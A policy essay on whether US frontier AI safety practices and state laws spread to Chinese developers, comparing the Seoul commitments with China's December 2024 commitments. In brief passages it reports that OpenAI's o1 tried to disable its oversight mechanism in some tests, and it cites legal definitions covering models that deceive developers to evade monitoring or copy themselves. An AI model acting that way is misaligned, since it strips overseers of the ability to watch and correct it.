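# Do US frontier AI safety practices spread to Chinese developers, and how can one tell?

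## The question, the practices and the Chinese actors

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Since 2023 the large US developers have adopted safety practices for these models. They write down which dangerous abilities they will look for, test for them before release, publish some of the results, and sometimes hold back access. California and New York have since put parts of these practices into law.

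One view is that US rules and laboratory commitments improve safety practice in China because Chinese developers copy them. The best-known evidence is a set of AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024. One signatory was DeepSeek, the start-up whose R1 model unsettled stock markets a month later. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the Chinese text with the commitments that sixteen companies had made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, found enough shared wording to think that Seoul had "directly inspired" the Chinese version. But he was comparing documents only a month after the signing, and the Seoul text was international, so the claim that the US influences Chinese practice goes well beyond what his comparison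 shows.

Diffusion is the spread of a rule or practice from one place to another, where the first adoption makes the later one more likely. Uptake means only that a Chinese developer has adopted the practice. If a Chinese company publishes a risk policy because its own models have begun to worry its engineers, or because a ministry asked for one, that is uptake but not diffusion from the US. Uptake may also exist only on paper, as when a company signs a promise to test its models and then does not test them.

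Whether US safety practices spread to Chinese developers affects whether a US measure is worth adopting. A common objection is that such measures burden US companies while Chinese competitors carry on as before. This objection is much weaker if Chinese developers follow US practice. The measure's value is then its effect in the US plus an added benefit that depends on how much more likely it makes Chinese adoption. If Chinese developers would have acted the same way anyway, the added benefit is zero, and advocates who count it overstate the measure's value. If Chinese developers copy US practices, a US company that drops one may also do harm beyond its own models.

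### Five practices

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, is an early example. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government press release announcing the Seoul commitments, which OpenAI joined, its head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, called the commitments a step towards "broader implementation" of practices like the Preparedness Framework. So at least one US company hoped its own practice would spread.

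Before releasing a model, a company tests it for the dangerous capabilities identified in its framework. Testers try to find out whether the model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. OpenAI rated its 2024 model o1 "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its framework at the time allowed release only if a model was rated medium or below with safeguards in place.

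Developers then publish safety results, usually in a document called a system card or model card, and these results can be unflattering. OpenAI reported that in one test, o1 tried to switch off its oversight mechanism in 5 percent of cases, which Singer cites as an example of companies documenting risks in their own products.

Staged release means giving access to a model in steps, with tests or safeguards between them. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, starting with the smallest version in February, followed by two intermediate sizes and then the full model in November. It used the time between releases to watch for misuse.

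Incident reporting, the fifth practice, is a duty to tell an authority when something has gone badly wrong. California's law, for example, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer has 15 days after discovering this to inform the state.

### Company promises and state law

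The first four practices began as company policies, which companies can rewrite, and lawmakers became involved later. California's SB 53 opens with findings that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as best practice, but that reporting is neither consistent nor sufficient. The law's text is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

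SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

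New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) point out in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* that much of the final text comes word for word from California's law. The New York act shortens the normal deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and requires large developers to register with the state.

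The first version of the RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed both provisions, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The laws in both states mostly require disclosure. Companies choose their own thresholds and methods and must then stick to them. A Chinese developer that followed these laws would publish more about its models but could still release a dangerous one if its own framework permitted it.

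"US rules" therefore means state rules, which are still changing. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also begins in 2027 and brings back the independent audit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Attempts in Washington to override state AI laws had produced no statute by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal rules on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and one of its two sponsors now wants to let states exceed them.

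The laws may apply directly to some Chinese companies, which makes copying harder to identify. New York's Act covers frontier models that operate wholly or partly in the state, regardless of where the developer has its headquarters, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have revenues many times the Act's threshold. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a given model of theirs meets the computing threshold, and Chinese developers have worked hard to train with less computing power because US export controls have left them short of advanced chips. New York's first version would also have covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs (a technique known as distillation), but the amendments dropped that too. If a Chinese company did fall under the Act, its published framework would be evidence of legal compliance, but little evidence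 of whether Chinese developers imitate American ones.

### A partly international text

The Seoul commitments complicate the picture further. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the summit and secured the signatures. Of the sixteen original signatories, nine were American by the count in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*; the others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, whose only signatory was Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and he doubts that they were absent for lack of interest. The UK government added later signatories to the official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025.

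The document still draws heavily on American ideas. The UK government said the commitments built on US companies' earlier voluntary commitments, the international Hiroshima Code of Conduct, and agreements from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. OpenAI had largely met the central promise, to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, before the Seoul summit. But a Chinese company that borrows from the Seoul commitments is borrowing practices that US companies did much to develop, through a text sponsored by the British and South Korean governments. How much of the credit belongs to the US depends on whether those governments could have produced something similar if American companies had not acted first. They might have produced a more limited version, though it is hard to see what they would have modelled its frameworks on.

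### The Chinese developers

Seven companies come up repeatedly in the evidence. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), profiles the first four in the table and lists the rest among China's significant developers.

| Developer | What it is | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer | DeepSeek V and R series |
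| Alibaba | Technology group and China's leading cloud provider | Qwen |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Start-up from Tsinghua University, with technology groups and state entities among its investors | GLM |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors | Kimi |
| Tencent | Technology group | Hunyuan |
| ByteDance | Technology group that created TikTok | Doubao, Seed |
| MiniMax | Start-up | MiniMax |

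The Chinese developers differ in ways that matter for safety practice. Alibaba can maintain a whole family of models on its own cloud, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each concentrate scarce computing power on a single flagship model and have less to spare for other work. Even so, in June 2026 DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department in pursuit of artificial general intelligence, and Z.ai planned to spend the proceeds of its domestic stock listing on the same goal, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026).

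Meinhardt and colleagues judged that by December 2025 the best Chinese open models performed close to the state of the art on the major benchmarks. They warned that developers report many of those scores themselves and that independent tests often give different results. Even allowing for this, the models were strong enough for frontier safety practices to be relevant to them.

### The official and semi-official bodies

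Chinese companies work much more closely with the state than American ones do, so it helps to know which organizations are behind a given document. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes and steers the sector. Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models and announced the December 2024 commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium of companies under MIIT's guidance, led the effort to produce those commitments.

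In 2019 and 2020 the alliance's working groups, led by CAICT officials, drew up recommendations and a self-discipline pledge. Singer traces China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to these documents, so the alliance's voluntary texts can be early versions of binding rules.

Binding rules on what AI systems may say to the public come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It led the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which requires providers to carry out safety assessments. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the technical standards for conducting them. The meaning of "safety" in both the regulation and the standards differs from American usage. The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, and the assessments under the 2023 rules aim chiefly at politically sensitive content, as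 Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*. A Chinese company can therefore test its models thoroughly for the regulator without checking whether they could help someone make biological weapons.

Work on the more extreme risks is done largely by researchers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, evaluates models. Singer and colleagues place it among a handful of Chinese institutions with substantial work on safety testing, some of it on catastrophic risks, though they say the quality is sometimes unclear. The laboratory belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. At the time of Singer and colleagues' study, CnAISDA mainly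 represented China abroad and showed few signs of testing models itself. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise and AI safety consultancy, is a plausible channel for foreign ideas because it convenes discussions between Chinese and foreign experts and one of its staff helped write the International AI Safety Report.

### What open weights change

Most of the seven developers publish at least some of their models with open weights. The weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output, and publishing them lets anyone download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can see how people use it, block an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. Several US practices implicitly depend on that kind of control.

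Safety practices that are completed before release transfer well enough to open-weight models. A company can write a framework, test a model and publish the results whether or not it then uploads the weights. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, for example, has a section on safety evaluations. But the test results are harder to interpret when the weights are public, because they describe the model as released, and someone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. To account for this, a test would have to measure what the model can do after such retraining.

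Developers of open-weight models can still stage a release, but with less control. OpenAI released GPT-2, which was downloadable, in stages by size, and a developer can also run a model behind its own interface for some months before publishing the weights. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall downloaded copies or reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted users. The duty to protect against theft is also limited. Both SB 53 and the Seoul commitments, in the copy held by AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), cover securing *unreleased* weights, so for an open model the duty ends on release day.

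Open release weakens incident reporting most, because the developer often has no way of learning that an incident took place. Meinhardt and colleagues note that no central source shows where open models end up, but the partial figures they collect suggest how widely Chinese models are reused. In September 2025, 63 percent of the new modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were based on a Chinese model.

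This makes some of the evidence on Chinese conduct hard to interpret. A Chinese developer that does not restrict access to a powerful model may be indifferent to the risk, or it may care about the risk but have a business that depends on openness. Beijing has also backed open-source AI since its national AI plan of 2017, and presents it abroad as a contrast to American export controls and closed models. Meinhardt and colleagues do not assume this support is permanent, and think a serious accident or a national security threat could lead the government to restrict open releases quickly.

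## Ways a practice can cross borders, and the sign each one leaves

Political scientists have long asked why one government adopts a policy after another has. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) proposed four answers in their introduction to a symposium on the worldwide spread of liberal economic and political policies: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Gilardi (2016) finds that scholars generally agree on the last three.

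These theories concern governments, but most US safety practices began as company policies. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) offer a parallel sociological theory for organisations. They argue that organisations in the same field become similar through coercive, mimetic and normative processes. The first two correspond roughly to coercion and emulation. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members take the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

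### Coercion, competition, learning and emulation

A practice spreads by coercion when a powerful outsider attaches a penalty or a reward to adopting it. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007), a review of diffusion theories, gives the example of powerful states and international lenders that threaten sanctions or promise aid to secure free trade or fiscal restraint. An AI equivalent would be a US rule that let Chinese companies buy advanced chips only if they tested whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. US export controls provide such leverage, but Washington has used them to limit China's computing power, not to change how Chinese developers test models.

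Competition can spread a practice when those who don't adopt it lose business or investment to those who do. A country may cut its taxes, for example, because its neighbour did and investors might otherwise leave. If corporate customers chose AI suppliers partly by their published safety tests, a Chinese developer selling abroad would have to publish some too. Competition can also hold a practice back. A developer that delays a model for testing may lose users to one that does not, so each waits for the others to test first. People who object that US safety measures only burden US companies have this kind of competition in mind.

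Learning means adopting a practice because it worked elsewhere. For example, a Chinese laboratory might begin testing its models for hacking ability after American tests caught a dangerous model before release. In the conclusion to a book on the spread of liberal policies, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons judged that governments rarely have the information that textbook rational learning requires, and found much stronger support for competition and emulation. Such learning is particularly hard in frontier safety because the practices are meant to prevent rare disasters, and a year without a disaster is poor evidence that a framework prevented one. Companies can still learn smaller things from each other, for instance that a test is feasible, or that publishing an embarrassing result does not drive customers away.

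Emulation means copying a practice because of who adopted it first. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes it from learning, which focuses on the action rather than the actor. A child who avoids a stove after seeing someone burn a hand on it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating. Chinese companies would be emulating if they signed commitments resembling the Seoul text mainly to be seen among the world's leading laboratories. Emulation is more likely when nobody knows which safety measures work, because copying a respected company is then an easy way to look responsible.

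Learning, competition, imitation and coercion can all operate at once. Shipan and Volden tried to separate them by following the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and recording when each restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to tobacco. They measured learning by the share of a state's population already living under a similar local rule. For competition, they compared each city's population with that of nearby cities without the rule. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest larger city had already adopted the rule, and for coercion, they looked at state law.

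When they looked at imitation alone, a city whose larger neighbour had a rule was three times as likely to adopt one in a given year. Once they included the other mechanisms, the estimate fell to less than half its size (a coefficient of 0.456, or odds about 1.6 times as high), mainly because much of the apparent imitation was learning. When they measured each influence two years earlier, the imitation estimate fell further, by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Most imitation therefore happened soon after the larger city adopted its rule. Larger cities also learned more from others and imitated less.

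The smoking study does not transfer directly to AI. Its measure of learning records only the opportunity to learn. Shipan and Volden defend it because smoking restrictions turned out to work and cities rarely repealed them, but safety frameworks have no such record. Seven Chinese developers over a few years are also far too few for this kind of statistical analysis, so anyone judging their case has to look for traces in individual decisions.

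### Market access

Foreign law does not fit neatly under any of the four headings. A developer in Hangzhou faces no penalty under a Californian or European statute if it stays out of that market. Such laws can still spread through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to shape products worldwide. A company that wants to sell in a large market has to meet its rules. If making several versions of a product costs more than making one strict version, the company applies the strict rule everywhere, without a treaty or any pressure on its home government. It may then ask that government to impose the same rule on its domestic rivals, since it has already paid to comply.

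How far one market's AI rules change practice elsewhere depends on how easily a developer can treat markets differently. Safety training changes the model itself, so a developer with one model for all markets takes that training everywhere. A framework published to comply with New York law can also be read in Beijing. But a developer can report incidents only to New York, or add a filter only to its American service.

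A Chinese developer with few American customers could also leave the US market rather than comply with its rules. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the European market, wherever the company is based, so a Chinese developer might publish more about its models to comply with that law. That would be diffusion, but American rules would have little to do with it.

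### Galton's problem

In the late 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage and descent customs across some 350 peoples. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of these peoples might have borrowed a custom from one another or inherited it from a common source, in which case Tylor was counting one invention several times. Social scientists now use "Galton's problem" for the difficulty of telling borrowing from independent responses to similar conditions. Galton worried about missed borrowing, but with US and Chinese AI practices the more likely mistake is to see borrowing where both countries responded separately to the same shock.

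Developers in both countries can adopt the same practice without copying, because they face the same problem. Suppose the best models in both countries become able to find and exploit software flaws on their own, and engineers in both start testing for this ability. If the American models get there six months earlier, the American tests probably come first too, and the sequence looks exactly like copying. Gilardi warns against confusing convergence, the outcome in which policies grow more similar, with diffusion, a process that may or may not have produced it.

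Shipan and Volden controlled for factors that might lead cities to act alike independently, such as income, education and the share of adults who smoke. For AI developers, the most important control is what their models can do. If Chinese companies adopt a test whenever their own models reach a certain level, regardless of what US companies did that year, capability explains the adoption better than US influence does. If they adopt it long after reaching that level but soon after a prominent US company does, that would be evidence for diffusion.

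Arbitrary details can also be evidence of copying. Anyone worried about hacking might decide to test for it, but they would have no particular reason to choose California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. If a Chinese rule had the same deadline and the same list of exceptions, coincidence would be unlikely. Editors of old manuscripts similarly treat a shared mistake as better evidence of copying than a shared correct reading. But such a match would show only that the texts are connected. The Chinese drafters might have admired the original, tested the idea, or needed a text quickly because a ministry had asked for one.

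### Signs to look for

The table shows what one would expect to see if each explanation were the main one. Some entries, especially those on the speed of imitation and on who learns, follow from the smoking study. The others are inferences from how each mechanism works.

| Explanation | Order of events | Shared wording | Who adopts first | Depth of implementation | If the original adopter weakens its rule |
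|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Soon after a prominent foreign adoption | Close, including arbitrary details | Companies seeking international standing | Often only a public text | Copiers lose interest or weaken theirs too |
| Learning | After evidence that the practice works | Loose; methods match more than phrases | Companies with staff able to judge the evidence | Working procedures, adapted to the company's models | Little change, unless the reason is that the practice failed |
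| Market access | Around the date a foreign law takes effect | Follows the terms of the law | Companies with most to lose in that market | As deep as the foreign regulator can check, perhaps only for products sold there | Falls towards the new legal minimum |
| Domestic orders | Around a Chinese order or standard, whatever the US date | Follows Chinese official terms | The companies the order covers, at about the same time | As deep as Chinese officials check | No change until Chinese officials revise the order |
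| Shared shock | Soon after an incident or a jump in capability | Little beyond common technical terms | Companies whose models pose the new danger | Substantial, but aimed at that danger | No change while the danger lasts |

Shared wording is the easiest of these signs to collect, but it cannot rule out that Chinese companies are following their own government's orders. Officials may translate a foreign text and hand it to companies, which then obey their government but are still influenced by the foreign text. To credit the US, one would have to show that the officials would have written something weaker, or nothing, without the American example.

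Timing can mislead because people act ahead of rules they expect. Shipan and Volden report that North Carolina gave localities three months to pass their own smoking rules before it barred new ones. Localities passed 89 in those three months, compared with 16 in all the time before. A Chinese company may likewise adopt a practice because it expects to be ordered to, particularly since the industry alliance's voluntary texts have foreshadowed binding rules before.

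Orders from a higher authority can also discourage voluntary action. In the smoking data, a state law cut a city's odds of passing a similar rule by 26 percent, and a state law that barred local rules cut them by 94 percent. A Chinese developer that has passed the internet regulator's tests for political content might likewise consider its safety work finished, and the example of US developers would then influence it less than it would a company with no such tests to pass.

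The last column probably separates the explanations best, because it shows whether the later adopter still depends on the earlier one. If a US company dropped a test and Chinese developers dropped it within months, a shared danger would not explain well why they had adopted it, unless the danger had also receded. Gilardi notes that scholars can also study the abandonment of a policy as diffusion, but the smoking study doesn't help here, because Shipan and Volden removed each city from the data once it had adopted a rule. A published policy is also easy to leave on a website, so companies that copied it for appearances may keep the text long after they have stopped caring about it. An outsider would have to check their tests and releases to notice.

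### What carries a practice

Published documents are the most obvious way for a practice to spread across borders. Anyone can translate a safety framework or a system card, so the companies need no contact with each other. These documents convey definitions and thresholds well, but they rarely contain enough detail for a reader to run the same tests.

Summits give company representatives a common text to sign by a deadline. They also introduce attendees to new ideas. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes panels at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai on technical verification and the risks of AI agents, and suggests that many in the audience were hearing about these subjects for the first time.

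Shared test software is better evidence of borrowing than similar phrasing, because a laboratory that uses the software also adopts some of its builders' choices about how to run a test. Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations in 2025 that resembled US and British ones in both the risks studied and the methods, and it ran some of its work on Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute. But Inspect is British, so its use is more direct evidence of foreign influence in general than of US influence.

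Researchers who change employers can bring knowledge that no document contains, such as which tests give false reassurance and how to persuade a product team to wait. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024), an article about Powell's later reflections on his theory, describes how employees who move between organisations, and consultants who advise them, make those organisations more alike. When budget cuts hit the New York television station WNET, consultants steered it towards the same top-down structure as other broadcasters. In China, the consultancy Concordia AI worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory on a framework for managing frontier risks, published in July 2025. A job change or a consultancy contract is often public knowledge, but outsiders seldom learn what knowledge or advice was passed on.

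Joint scientific work, such as the International AI Safety Report with its Chinese and foreign contributors, builds agreement about which risks are real. Politics can interrupt such work more easily than it can stop people from reading published documents. In March 2025 the US put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, an important convener of Chinese researchers, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer. The listing does not forbid scientific contact, but AI Frontiers expects it to deter some.

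### Three depths of uptake

At its shallowest, uptake means only that a company has signed a pledge or published a policy. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide.

A practice is adopted more fully when it becomes part of a company's internal procedure, so that someone has the job of running the tests, the tests happen before each release, and bad results go to a person with the authority to delay the launch. Outsiders can look for named teams, dated test reports and policies that the company revises as its models change. A detailed report on one model is weaker evidence than reports on every model, because a company can produce a single report without making testing routine.

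The deepest level is conduct that harms the company's own interests. The company delays a launch, loses users by restricting a powerful model, or publishes an embarrassing result. A company that accepts such losses is harder to suspect of adopting the practice for show, but the losses have to be real. A developer that keeps its best model off download sites may be worried about misuse, or it may simply earn more by selling access. Clearer evidence would be a stated safety reason, a supporting test result, and a decision that lost the company money.

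Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) distinguish fidelity, which is how closely an adopted practice resembles the original, from extensiveness, which is how far the adopter implements it. A Chinese company could copy an American framework almost word for word and never use it. Another could write a very different one, suited to open-weight models, and run serious tests before every release. A comparison of texts would score the copied framework higher, although the second company's models would probably be safer. Ansari and colleagues expect adaptation to depend on fit, meaning how well a practice suits the adopter's needs, aims and structure. An open-weight developer that adopted an American framework but left out restricted access would be adapting it to improve the fit.

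## Comparing the Seoul text with the Chinese commitments of December 2024

The Seoul commitments open with a passage in which companies promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to follow eight "current best practices". Eight numbered paragraphs then cover how a company should assess severe risks, decide which are intolerable, act when a model comes too close to them, and account for all this publicly. AGORA collected its copy of the text in September 2024, so that copy should be close to what Chinese drafters would have found that autumn.

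The Chinese document is shorter, with a preamble and six commitments. The China AI Industry Alliance (2024) issued it with the names of the first seventeen signatories. Most of the clauses reappear almost unchanged in a revision, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CAICT released the revision in Chinese and English together, so a reader can use it to check whether a resemblance in English also exists in Chinese.

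| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming inside and outside the company, for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before a release or update, with a focus on general abilities and on fields such as health care and finance | Altered |
| Risk thresholds | Levels of intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines | Altered |
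| Stopping | No development or deployment if the risk stays above the threshold | Nothing | Missing |
| Organisation | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A designated leader and specialised teams | Same, but more specific |
| Facts about models | Capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses | Capabilities, limitations, fields of use, potential risks | Nearly the same |
| Safety policy | A published framework by the French summit, and further detail for home governments | Disclosure of safety measures, with no deadline | Altered |
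| Model weights | Protection of unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | Nothing specific | Missing |
| Data and infrastructure | Nothing specific | Encryption, access controls, checks for tampered training data, simulated break-ins, emergency procedures | Added |
| Open source | Nothing | "Appropriate" safety measures | Added |
| Research | Societal risks of frontier models | Risks in new applications such as agents and robots | Altered |
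| Public benefit | Help with the world's greatest challenges | Help with society's most pressing challenges | Same |
| Outside involvement | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and an account of their part in risk assessment | General oversight by "all stakeholders" | Mostly missing |
| Information sharing; labels on AI-generated audio and images | Both | Neither | Missing |

### Signs of copying

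Singer bases his claim of direct inspiration on similar promises and "sometimes identical language". In both texts, companies promise to red-team their models (have testers attack them to find weaknesses) and to tell the public what the models can and cannot do. But the two English versions share only phrases of a few words, far less than New York's lawmakers copied from California's law.

The order of the promises is better evidence of copying. Seoul's list of best practices covers red-teaming, security, public reporting on models, research, and the use of AI against the world's greatest challenges. Chinese commitments II to VI cover the same five subjects in the same order. Five subjects can be arranged in 120 ways, although some arrangements are more natural than others, since a company has to test a model before it can describe the model's limits. The last subject is harder to explain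 this way, because a company can make its models safe without promising to help solve society's problems, and nothing about safety requires that promise to come last, straight after research. Such a small, arbitrary detail suggests copying, but "AI for good" is a stock phrase in Chinese policy, so a Chinese drafter might have put that promise last anyway.

These parallels mostly survive in the Chinese of the 2025 revision. The term for red-teaming, 红队测试, is a literal translation of the English one, and the clause on models lists functions, fields of use and limitations. In the closing promise, the Chinese refers only to "challenges facing society", while the English adds "pressing", so the English version matches the Seoul text slightly more closely.

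The drafters could easily have known the Seoul text. Zhipu had signed it, and the UK government's announcement carried endorsements from three prominent people in Chinese AI: Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for long-term AI, and Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI.

The Chinese drafters adopted most fully the part of the Seoul text with the clearest American origin, its eight best practices. These closely follow the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The Seoul text also included thresholds and a promise not to deploy a model, which were not on the White House list, and the Chinese text has little on thresholds and omits the promise. This supports the case for American influence, but it also means that the Chinese drafters could have written commitments II to VI from the White House list without using the Seoul text.

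Only commitment I of the Chinese text has clear counterparts in Seoul's numbered paragraphs. Both texts commit companies to assigning responsibility for safety and managing risks across the AI life cycle. These ideas are common in risk management, so the overlap is weak evidence of which document the drafters used.

### What the Chinese text changed

Under the Seoul commitments, a company has to set the threshold at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose that threshold, give specific examples and monitor how close its models come to it. If it cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model. A signatory of the Chinese text only has to set "realistic safety risk baselines". In the Chinese of the 2025 revision, the word for "realistic" means something closer to "in line with actual needs". In computer security, a baseline is usually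 the minimum set of protections a system must have, not a level of danger it must not reach. The Chinese text also sets no consequence for missing a baseline.

Suppose testers find that a new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and that no filter reliably stops it. The Seoul commitments would require the company to hold the model back, but it could plausibly release the model without breaking any of the six Chinese commitments if it had a safety team, tested the model, and mentioned the risk in the documentation.

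Singer suggests an economic reason for the difference. Beijing wants AI to boost growth and is still trying to reassure companies after the regulatory crackdown on the technology sector during the pandemic. Red lines might have looked like a return to heavy regulation. A simpler possibility is that some companies would not have signed a text that could stop a launch. The drafters had probably considered red lines and catastrophic risks. *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's (2025) review of the previous year, describes a September 2024 report by CAICT, the think tank that announced the commitments three months later. The report covered chemical, biological and nuclear misuse and loss of control, all dangers that thresholds are meant to catch. In March 2024, Chinese scientists and their foreign counterparts had agreed in Beijing on five red lines, including AI systems that copy themselves without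 permission or help build weapons.

The testing clause has a similar gap. Singer writes that companies promise in both texts to red-team for severe threats, but the Chinese text mentions no such threats. For large models, it calls for tests of general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and of performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law. Testers working from this list would check whether a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose, but would have no particular reason to check whether it could help design a pathogen. The Chinese text also omits the external red-teaming and independent evaluators in the Seoul text.

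An AI Frontiers article says that the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" Seoul's. This is fair for testing in general, organisation and public reporting, but too strong for thresholds and severe threats. Singer also co-wrote the article, so it is not an independent second opinion.

Security takes up more of the Chinese text than of the Seoul text, and it covers different things. The Seoul text addresses the theft of unreleased models. In the Chinese text, companies promise to protect training data from tampering, keep business secrets and user data private, and test their own infrastructure by simulating attacks. They also promise to have an emergency procedure that says who is responsible and how to improve afterwards. This is useful, but unlike California's law, the text does not require companies to report incidents to an authority. For companies that give their best models away, protecting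 data may matter more than protecting weights.

The Chinese commitments' line on open source fills a gap in the Seoul text. Singer links the line to China's strength in open models. But the commitments do not say which measures are "appropriate", so a company could claim to comply with anything from a usage licence to months of testing whether others can retrain the model to cause harm.

The two texts also differ in which models they cover. Seoul's definition of frontier AI limits the commitments to general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Chinese text applies to AI models in general, with extra attention to large ones. It uses the word "frontier" to describe research and new applications, such as agents and robots, rather than a level of capability. A company that makes facial recognition systems can therefore sign the Chinese text without expecting to build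 a dangerous general-purpose model.

An omission from the Chinese text can reflect existing law or government oversight rather than weaker standards. The text contains no promise to label AI-generated images and audio, but Chinese companies already had to do this by law, so a voluntary promise would have added little. Sheehan (2024) notes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that a regulation in force since January 2023 requires a digital watermark on all generated content and a conspicuous label where the content might mislead the public. Similarly, the Chinese text does not mention the government, while the Seoul text refers repeatedly to "home governments", whose views companies should seek on thresholds. The Chinese government did not need such a clause to have influence, because a ministry guided the alliance.

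### Who signed which text

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. The seventeen companies on the domestic December list include the big technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Four are model start-ups: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm are older AI companies, 360 sells security software, and the last two come from the state telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom. Some names are hard to recognise in AGORA's English copy, where DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu".

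Of the seven developers that matter most for this question, only Moonshot did not sign the Chinese commitments. Concordia AI reports that the heads of four Chinese start-ups, including Moonshot, discussed AI safety at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility of a model with its own intentions, so the company's absence from the signatories does not show that its leaders had ignored the risks. The head of Baichuan compared the most advanced AI to nuclear bombs. Of the four companies, only Zhipu signed the commitments six months later.

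In February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the UK government added MiniMax, 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic to the list of Seoul signatories, the news service MLex (2025) reported. By then, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed both texts, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent had signed only the Chinese one.

According to Singer, Chinese companies might sign a domestic text first because Beijing often launches its own project, in the Party's language, before it joins a similar international one. He argues that an idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if officials can trace it to Chinese roots. His main example is from 2023, when China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Chinese officials present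 the two as complementary.

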